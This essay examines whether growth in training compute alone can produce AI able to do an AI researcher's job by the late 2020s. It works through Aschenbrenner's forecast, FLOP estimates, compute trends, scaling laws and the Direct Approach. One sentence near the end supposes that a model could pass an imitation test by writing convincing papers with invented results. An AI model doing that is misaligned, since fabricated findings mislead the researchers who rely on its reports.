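# Can more computing power alone produce AI at the level of a human researcher by the late 2020s?

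## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters through training, in which a program runs the network on examples, measures its errors, and adjusts the parameters to reduce those errors. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute was growing about fourfold a year in 2024. Up to then, models trained with more compute had generally been more capable. Some forecasters expect that, between about 2027 and 2030, further increases in compute will produce models that can do the work of the researchers who build them. Others think that power, chips, data or time will run out first, or that today's methods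 are too inefficient to reach that level.

The best-known statement of the claim comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who later founded an AI investment firm. In June 2024, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of his series *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He extrapolated from the progress between OpenAI's GPT-2, which could barely string sentences together in 2019, and its GPT-4, which did well on high-school exams in 2023. He multiplied the growth in computing power by the gains from better algorithms, and expected a similar combined increase, roughly 100,000-fold, by the end of 2027. He also expected gains from what he calls "unhobbling", meaning changes such as letting a model reason step by step or operate a computer, which make a chatbot more like a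 coworker. He gave the forecast wide error bars and allowed that progress could stall if data ran short. The news site Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, reported that most experts did not expect general AI to develop out of the language models of the day, and that Aschenbrenner, as an investor in AI, was not a disinterested party.

The idea behind the forecast is older. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to exploit more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. Massive search defeated Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game, and Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He advised researchers to look for methods that scale, which he identified as search and learning,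 but did not say that any existing method would reach human ability just by being made larger. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, came much closer to that claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (May 2020). OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of its predecessor and used an already dated design. It could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to. Branwen's "strong" scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, simply training ever larger networks will produce more sophisticated behavior. He contrasted it with a "weak" hypothesis, which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, that researchers still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece and that computing power mainly helps them search.

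### How a model uses computation

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the ones before it. Branwen explains why this simple task might produce something like intelligence. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits of information to encode each one. Learning how common each letter is reduces that to about 5 bits, and learning vocabulary and common associations reduces it to about 2. People need roughly 0.7. Closing the remaining gap requires rare and difficult skills, such as keeping track of whether a person in a story is still alive. Even perfect use of "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character, so on this view the last small reductions in error require the most understanding. Branwen himself had doubts about the argument, because the signal for logical reasoning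 might be so faint that learning it would take more text than exists, or a model might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

Post-training comes next, and it increasingly includes reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this well because a computer can often check the answer. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts.

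Running a finished model, called inference, also takes computation. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses more computation on harder problems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, though larger pretraining runs still helped. One reason is that growth in pretraining paused. *Where have the really big AI models gone*, published in Transformer, attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. "More compute" can therefore mean a longer pretraining run, more practice on scored tasks, or more inference per question, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

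### Counting the operations

The unit for all three is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Aschenbrenner's factor of 100,000 is five orders of magnitude.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good worked example because Meta published so much about it. Epoch AI gives the hardware as 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 72 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision Meta used, but no large training run reaches the maximum, since chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Meta's Llama Team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports using 38 to 43% of capacity, which falls within the 30 to 50% that Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives as typical. Taking 40%:

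training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

= 16,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (72 × 86,400)

≈ 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP

A separate method checks the result without using hardware figures. For each token, the forward pass through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more, for a total of six. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports. The hardware estimate is slightly higher because Meta used at most 16,000 chips, and not that many throughout.

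Epoch AI estimates that training the original Transformer, the 2017 design from which nearly all current language models descend, took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took more than five million times as much. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

By the same arithmetic, using a model once takes far less computation than training it. At two operations per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token of input or output. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, as Aschenbrenner supposes, a million tokens corresponds to roughly a month of work. Generating them would take about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, or one 47-millionth of the computation used in training (leaving aside the extra computation needed for very long texts). This is why the claim's advocates expect that whoever trains a researcher-level model will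 be able to run a great many copies of it.

Under Epoch AI's definition, a FLOP count conventionally covers the final version of a system and leaves out earlier trial runs and failed experiments. It also doesn't measure how efficiently the operations were used. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute combines the FLOP count with algorithmic progress, so a run of 10^25 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of a reference year counts as 10^26. The combined figure is convenient for forecasting but doesn't show how much compute contributed by itself. That contribution is hard to isolate even for Llama 3. Meta kept the architecture deliberately conventional and used almost 50 times the compute of Llama 2, but the Llama Team credits the gains to better and more varied data as well as to scale.

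### What counts as a researcher

In his second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner calls the job "fairly straightforward". A researcher reads the literature, thinks of new questions, writes the code for experiments to test them, interprets the results and starts again. For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen asked eight AI researchers and engineers about their work and found a similar cycle with more steps. Writing and debugging code took a lot of their time, and they judged it the easiest part to automate. High-level planning took relatively little time but mattered greatly to a project's success, and they put it among the hardest parts to automate, along with interpreting results. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation.

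Models have since taken on much more, and Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) describes engineers and researchers handing over ever larger and more important pieces of their work. But the division Owen found still matters for deciding what counts as success. For this claim, researcher-level AI must be able to do the whole job, including choosing what to investigate and judging what the results mean. A system that can carry out any experiment a person specifies is an extremely good research engineer, but it doesn't meet this definition, even if it accounts for most of the work hours on a project.

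When AI automates only part of a project, the work left to people limits the speedup. If AI did 70% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 30% at their old speed, the project would go at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast. Aschenbrenner accepts this point and suspects that the last 10% of the job may be especially hard to automate, though he guesses that this would cause a delay of only a couple of years.

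Researcher-level AI is also narrower than general AI, which usually means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Aschenbrenner treats the two as the same. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that could fully do an AI researcher's or engineer's job, and expects such a system to handle more or less any job a person can do remotely. But AI research happens entirely on computers, with no patients or laboratory animals, and many of its experiments produce a number that shows whether the idea worked. A system could master that work and still do poorly in a courtroom. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to quickly remove any remaining obstacles to doing other jobs, but that is a further prediction and needs its own evidence.

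### Three versions of the claim

The strict claim is that more compute, with today's methods unchanged, is enough for researcher-level AI. Testing it would require keeping a training recipe fixed and increasing only the computation. Steady improvement toward the human level on real research would support the claim, while it would count against the claim if performance flattened out well below that level or the recipe ran out of data. AI companies have little reason to run this experiment at full scale, because they change the recipe with every new model.

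Aschenbrenner himself does not hold the strict claim. In 2024 he estimated that Llama 3 had already used a large part of the usable text on the internet, and wrote that without some new approach, pretraining would plateau however much companies spent. He hoped for better data efficiency, meaning that a model learns more from the same material, as a student learns more from a textbook by working through the exercises than by skimming the pages.

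The MATH benchmark, a set of high-school competition problems published in 2021, shows how the versions of the claim get confused. The best models solved about 5% of the problems. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced the benchmark, said that relying on larger budgets and models alone would be impractical and that progress would probably need new algorithms. A year later the best score was 50%. Aschenbrenner presents this as another defeat for people who bet against deep learning. He is right about the timing, since researchers surveyed about the benchmark had expected little progress. But Google's Minerva reached 50% by sampling 64 answers to each problem and taking a majority vote, and Aschenbrenner elsewhere credits step-by-step reasoning with a large share of the gains in mathematics. New methods did arrive, as the paper had said would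 probably be necessary, though they were simple and came quickly.

That outcome fits the broad claim that more compute is enough if algorithms also keep improving at their usual pace. The claim would gain support if models reached researcher-level performance while effective compute followed its trend. It would be weakened if algorithmic progress slowed markedly, or if effective compute stayed on trend but models didn't get better at choosing questions and judging results. Even success would not show how much compute had contributed, which depends partly on what algorithmic progress itself requires. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year, which suggests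 that some algorithmic progress depends on compute. Yet he concluded that capping developers' compute would probably not slow innovation dramatically, so a good part of it seems to need little compute.

The indirect claim is that compute is enough because AI systems running on it will find the missing algorithms. Aschenbrenner imagines the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers future systems that handle the entire development cycle, from research questions to testing. In this form, the argument starts with researcher-level AI and explains what happens afterwards. To explain how the first such system comes about, it needs the more modest premise that models that are not yet full researchers will speed up the search for algorithms enough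 to reach that level. Signs of this would be AI-devised methods that match the best human ones, or a measurable rise in the pace of algorithmic progress traceable to AI labor. If AI did more and more of the work and the pace stayed the same, that would count against the premise.

One reason it might stay the same is that new ideas need testing, and adding a million researchers doesn't add chips to run the tests. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck. He still thinks automated researchers could use the available compute ten times as efficiently, by avoiding bugs and choosing experiments more carefully, but this is a guess, supported mainly by conversations with colleagues. He also passes on an objection from his friend James Bradbury that if research effort mattered so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning would contribute more to progress at the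 leading companies.

Most prominent advocates, then, hold the broad or the indirect claim, and often both, while critics have tended to argue against the strict one. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an early essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the argument that the GPT series would lead to general AI as its error kept falling. It predicts that bigger models will not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, though they might one day serve as parts of a general AI. An advocate of the broad claim could accept nearly all of that without changing their position much. The mismatch also helps the critics, because a success that depended on a new training method or a new way of using the model is weak evidence that compute alone would have been enough.

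## Trend extrapolation and how much more compute it calls for

A forecast requires an estimate of how much more effective compute a researcher-level model would take. Aschenbrenner uses the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 as his measure.

### Aschenbrenner's count

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner starts from Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in 2019, GPT-3 about 3 × 10^23 in 2020, and GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 in 2023. He puts the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 3,000- to 10,000-fold, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. The step to GPT-3 came unusually fast because OpenAI could move from a small experiment to filling an existing data center, whereas GPT-4 required a new and much bigger cluster. Aschenbrenner thinks better algorithms contributed another one to two orders of magnitude over the same period. Together, these gains increased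 effective compute by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude.

He then does the same sum for the period from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. He thought a training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars very likely by then, which would give two orders of magnitude more physical compute than GPT-4 had. A cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he thought plausible, would give close to three. For algorithms he extends a trend of about half an order of magnitude a year and allows a wide range around it:

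physical compute + algorithms = (2 to 3) + (1 to 3) = 3 to 6 orders of magnitude

His best guess is about five orders of magnitude, the 100,000-fold increase in the headline forecast. That is slightly generous given his own inputs. He called two orders of magnitude from compute very likely, and his best guess for algorithms is another two, which makes four. Reaching five requires either the $100 billion cluster or unusually large gains from algorithmic discoveries.

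He counted unhobbling separately from this sum, as an additional gain, because he had no good way to convert it into the same units. He cited tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on tasks where a model has to act over many steps. The GPT-4 base model succeeded at 5% of them, the version OpenAI released at 20%, and a version with better post-training and tools at nearly 40%, all with the same pretraining. He expected the biggest further gain to come from longer thinking. GPT-4 could reason coherently for hundreds of tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, and he wanted models to do so for millions, equivalent to months. To estimate how much this might help, he used a result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play made up for one order of magnitude less in training. At that rate, four extra orders of magnitude of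 inference compute would be equivalent to about three of pretraining. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the rate may be quite different for research.

The argument is therefore a version of the broad claim. Aschenbrenner writes that algorithmic progress, including unhobbling, may account for most of the gains. Compute alone would provide two to three orders of magnitude, which is between a third and two-thirds of the effective increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and none of the changes that turned a text predictor into a useful assistant. If methods stayed at GPT-4's level, getting all 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from physical compute would take a training run of roughly 6 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Aschenbrenner doesn't forecast anything near that for 2027.

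### From compute to ability

To relate amounts of computation to human researchers, Aschenbrenner compares the models to students at different levels of schooling. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler because it had trouble counting to five and summarized articles barely better than a program that picked three of their sentences at random. He likens GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. By this ranking, another jump of the same size should reach the level of a PhD or an expert. He grants that comparing AI with human intelligence this way is "difficult and flawed", but finds it informative.

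Critics reply that the scale is arbitrary, and on this point I think they are plainly right.

The labels rank the models but don't measure the distance between them. Nobody has shown that preschool is as far from high school as high school is from research, so "another jump of the same size" is defined only in FLOP, not in ability. The ranking also depends on which abilities are tested. Preschoolers learn to use unfamiliar tools, get along with other children, and keep learning for decades, while GPT-2 could do none of this. GPT-4 did well on high-school exams but would have ranked much lower on carrying out a project lasting several weeks. Aschenbrenner attributes such gaps to hobbling and says the raw intelligence is mostly there. The label "high-schooler" then describes a GPT-4 that someone might build by fixing its defects, and it is hard to say what failure would show the label to be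 wrong.

Aschenbrenner's better argument is the record on benchmarks, which doesn't depend on the school labels. MMLU, a collection of exam questions that its creators hoped would last, appeared in 2020, and within about three years the best models scored around 90%. In June 2024 he named GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, as one of the hardest tests left. Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% on it, and specialists in the relevant field scored about 80%. He correctly predicted that models would master it within a generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his predictions, reports scores of 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If new models keep passing tests that older ones failed, it is reasonable to expect that to continue, even without knowing how much harder each test is than the last. But these exams have answer keys, so they don't measure the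 parts of a researcher's job that can't be graded that way.

The GPQA result is also hard to credit to training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only about three times as much as GPT-4. Models therefore beat the benchmark on schedule with perhaps half an order of magnitude more training compute, or less.

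The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one score, supports the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Progress sped up while most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

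### The record since GPT-4

In December 2026 Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest estimate for any model. Epoch AI's current figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25. If that is rounded to 2 × 10^25, the increase is about 47-fold, or 1.7 orders of magnitude.

| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
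|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 4 × 10^21 | 1/5,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 1/67 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3 times |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 23 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 47 times |

Aschenbrenner forecast that compute would grow by two to three orders of magnitude from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, so growth of 1.7 orders of magnitude by September 2026 is close to his path. That is about threefold growth a year, almost exactly his rate of half an order of magnitude a year. Growth has been faster over longer periods. Our World in Data finds 4.3-fold growth a year among notable models since 2010, and Epoch AI finds fivefold growth a year among frontier language models since 2020.

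Growth in training compute has been uneven. OpenAI used to increase it about 100-fold with each full GPT generation, and two more such steps after GPT-4 would have put GPT-6 at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 200 times Astra's estimate. GPT-5 did not follow this pattern. According to Epoch AI, until 2024 developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then let them match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining, so extra post-training became a better use of compute. Chips were also scarce. An analyst told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000, which it also needed to serve customers and run experiments.

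OpenAI was not necessarily using less compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and most of that is not included in the FLOP counts. Epoch AI also expected training runs to start growing again with GPT-6, and the compute estimate for Astra is about 15 times that for GPT-4.5. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes Astra as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. At 40% of capacity, 100,000 H100s would need about nine months to perform the estimated 9.4 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI used newer and faster Blackwell chips, so the estimate is at least plausible.

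About half of the notable models have no compute figure, though, and many of those are the newest leading models. The seven models with the highest listed compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, so we can learn little from the list about Anthropic's largest runs, and some unlisted model may have used more compute than Astra. The available figures are also rough. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes 90% ranges of threefold either way for confident estimates, tenfold for likely ones and 31-fold for speculative ones. Even with a threefold error either way, Astra could have used from 16 to 140 times as much compute as GPT-4.

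When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI may estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores, as it did for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such estimates are useful for filling in a chart, but citing them as evidence that compute determines benchmark scores would be circular.

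AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, written in autumn 2025, found the new base models underwhelming and the progress from unhobbling impressive. It asks whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if the whole jump in ability came from unhobbling. His forecast would be, since he predicted those gains and gave them a large role, but the strict claim that compute alone is enough would get no support. However, reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use a great deal of compute. A new method that makes extra compute useful is both an advance in algorithms and a reason to buy more chips, and we can't separate the two using a chart of training FLOP.

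### Projecting the trend

A convenient target for projection is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is 10,000 times GPT-4 and roughly matches the increase in raw compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling judged a run of that size feasible by 2030, given its estimates of power and chip supply. From Astra's level it is a 213-fold increase. At a growth factor of g a year, the time required is:

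years = log(213) / log(g)

At 4.3-fold growth a year, this gives 2.33 / 0.63, or about 3.7 years from September 2026. The table shows the same calculation for two slower rates. Each scenario assumes that one rate holds throughout.

| Growth per year | End of 2027 (FLOP) | End of 2028 (FLOP) | Reaches 2 × 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3-fold | 6.3 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2030 |
| 3.3-fold | 4.4 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^28 | 2031 |
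| 2.5-fold | 3.1 × 10^27 | 7.7 × 10^27 | 2032 |

The fastest of the three rates continues the long-run trend for notable models. The middle rate matches the growth of the largest single data center, whose computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Construction plans roughly support this rate. Meta's Hyperion site should have computing capacity equal to 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, and running all of it for 100 days at 40% utilization would yield about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. The slowest rate matches the growth since 2024 in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which grew about sixfold in 2023 before slowing. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, though it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

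For a few years the leading companies can grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the total at the end of that year. If they started from 20% and grew fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would use about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that they could grow little faster than the industry, and fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its AI investment every year from a level of around $1 trillion. The slowdown hasn't clearly begun. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold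 at OpenAI. A plausible mixed path would keep to 4.3-fold annual growth until the end of 2028 and then drop to 2.5-fold, reaching 2 × 10^29 in early 2031.

In all three scenarios, the largest training run by the end of 2027 uses 150 to 310 times as much compute as GPT-4, an increase of 2.2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude. That is within Aschenbrenner's range for physical compute. Adding his best guess of two orders of magnitude from algorithms brings the increase in effective compute to 4.2 to 4.5 orders of magnitude, a little short of his five and about equal to the low end of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The broad claim's arithmetic has therefore held up fairly well, though how effective compute translates into ability is still a guess. The strict claim does much worse, because reproducing even the low end of that jump with compute alone would take 6 × 10^29 FLOP, which the largest run would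 reach in 2031 at the fastest growth rate and 2033 at the slowest.

Aschenbrenner has another argument for expecting general AI soon, which doesn't depend on the school comparison. He says that someone who doesn't know how much effective compute general AI requires should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude instead of years. By his estimate, companies are crossing about five orders of magnitude in four years, compared with 1 to 1.5 a decade from Moore's law at its fastest, so much of the probability should fall in this decade. The argument assumes, without independent support, that the requirement lies in the range companies are about to cross. He accepts that if this burst of growth doesn't produce general AI, the wait could be lengthy, because spending can't outgrow the economy for long. Chip performance per dollar has lately improved by about 49% a year. If that continued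 but budgets for training runs stopped growing, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would arrive around 2040.

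## Scaling-law experiments and what more compute buys

The projections estimate when each amount of compute will be available. To find out how much each amount improves a model, researchers have trained hundreds of models of different sizes and measured how far errors fall as compute increases. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such measurements.

The usual measure of error is the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right token a 5% chance has a loss of about 3, and one that gives it a 14% chance has a loss of about 2. No model can reach zero, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable.

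### The two founding experiments

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. As long as model size and data grew together, loss followed a simple formula in compute, C:

loss ∝ C^(−0.050)

The exact design of the network hardly mattered. Networks with the same number of parameters had nearly the same loss even when their ratios of width to depth differed by a factor of 40. This was the first good experimental evidence for something like the strict claim, since the same design kept improving as it grew. The team also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, and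 by 2021 were training models of 175 to 530 billion parameters on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

The advice turned out to be wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced much of the disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model. Developers lower this rate gradually during training, but Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which distorted the comparison between short and long runs.

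DeepMind then tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as its existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and beat the 63.4% that forecasters had predicted for the best model a year later. Apart from a few small changes, such as a better optimizer, the whole gain came from dividing the same compute differently between model size and training data. So this experiment, which gave scaling laws their modern form, is also a clear example of progress without more compute.

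In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later found a mistake in one of DeepMind's three methods. They recovered 240 data points from the colors of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and its error ranges were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with DeepMind's other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The main conclusion still holds, but the corrected constants greatly change long extrapolations.

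### Working the numbers

With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

The Chinchilla formula separates out a part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens,

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E stands for the unpredictability of the text, the second term for the limits of a finite model, and the third for the limits of finite data. The corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. Training takes about 6ND operations, and Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, shows that dividing these in the best way between N and D leaves a formula in compute alone:

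loss = E + K × C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α + β) ≈ 0.178

Ten times the compute therefore removes about a third of the reducible loss (the part above E), and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute. The table applies the formula to the amounts of compute in earlier and possible future models. Its losses are predictions for a hypothetical model trained the Chinchilla way, not measurements of the models named.

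| Training compute (FLOP) | Model with that compute | Tokens needed | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^21 | GPT-2 | 0.12 trillion | 0.38 | 2.20 |
| 5.8 × 10^23 | Chinchilla | 1.3 trillion | 0.16 | 1.97 |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | 7.5 trillion | 0.084 | 1.90 |
| 9.4 × 10^26 | GPT-6 Astra | 49 trillion | 0.042 | 1.86 |
| 2 × 10^29 | none yet | 670 trillion | 0.016 | 1.83 |

The 47-fold increase in compute from GPT-4 to Astra halves the reducible loss but lowers the total loss by only about 2%. The bottom rows are also long extrapolations. Astra took about 1,600 times as much compute as Chinchilla, and the standard error on E, the irreducible loss, is 0.03, nearly twice the reducible loss the formula predicts at 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

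### Loss and research ability

In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues both sides of the scaling debate through an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Believer points out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The Skeptic answers that models already predict the next token better than people do. I find this a strong reply, because GPT-4 could not do research at a human level, so human-level loss is not enough for that.

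Loss is an average over every token in the training text, and most tokens have little to do with research. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large, varied test collection. It did better on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, but slightly worse on college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. These few reversals could be chance, but the average loss can improve while a particular skill does not. Long projects pose another problem, because internet text mostly records the results of months of work and leaves out the false starts.

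In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) leave open how AI ability depends on compute. They write that scaling laws have predicted improvement well over a limited range, but that simple ones sometimes break down. Progress will be steady if ability rises by a fixed step for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and explosive if ability rises in proportion to effective compute.

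### The direct approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to get from loss to ability by way of imitation. Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a human expert or a model wrote it. If E really is the unpredictability of human writing, the reducible loss equals the average evidence that each token gives the judge. A perfect judge who starts at even odds will on average reach 90% confidence after about

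tokens = 1.76 / reducible loss

An ideal judge would need 11 tokens to tell Chinchilla's output from human writing. Human judges miss most of the clues and need more text, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply that number by a "slowdown" factor. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median slowdown of 53, taken from an internal poll, which means Chinchilla could fool a human judge for about 600 tokens. Under this method, a model that can fool a judge for the length of a scientific paper, roughly 5,600 tokens, counts as at least as competent as the scientists it imitates.

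With the corrected Chinchilla constants, these inputs require a reducible loss of 1.76 × 53 / 5,600 = 0.017, which takes about 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP. That is close to the size of the training run expected in 2030 to 2032 if the trends continue. With DeepMind's original constants, the requirement is about 10^31 FLOP. The slowdown factor matters even more. In Epoch AI's poll, its 15th percentile was about 10 and its 85th was 290. The lower value raises the requirement to about 2 × 10^33 FLOP, while the higher one lowers it to about 10^25, less than GPT-4 used. Nobody had measured this factor, but Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to do so, in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure of its source.

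Epoch AI combined the approach with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms, and estimated a 57% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2030, with a median of 2029. It didn't present these figures as its authors' overall view. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) quotes a median of 2033 from another version of the same model and finds the results fairly sensitive to both the slowdown and the required length. Using the same approach, Liu's *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (2024) calculates that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI tests the broad claim, in which algorithms and hardware also improve, while Liu tests the strict claim by only making GPT bigger.

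Barnett and Besiroglu call their result an upper bound because a model can be good at a task without imitating people. A Go program, for example, can beat every human player with moves no human would make. The bound is uncertain, though, because it assumes that a scaling law for web text also holds for scientific papers, and that E measures the unpredictability of the text and not just the limit of one kind of network. A more serious problem is that a judge who only reads a paper can't tell whether the experiments took place, so a model could pass by learning to write convincing papers with invented results.

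### Are the returns poor?

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that scaling laws are evidence that AI scales poorly. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, Kaplan's exponent means that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a method practical when the compute it needs grows faster than the third power. Ord thinks better algorithms don't change this, because they divide the compute needed by a constant, about three each year, and leave the exponent the same. He told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that the field had already used a millionfold increase in compute to halve the error once, and that "probably it's game over" after one more halving.

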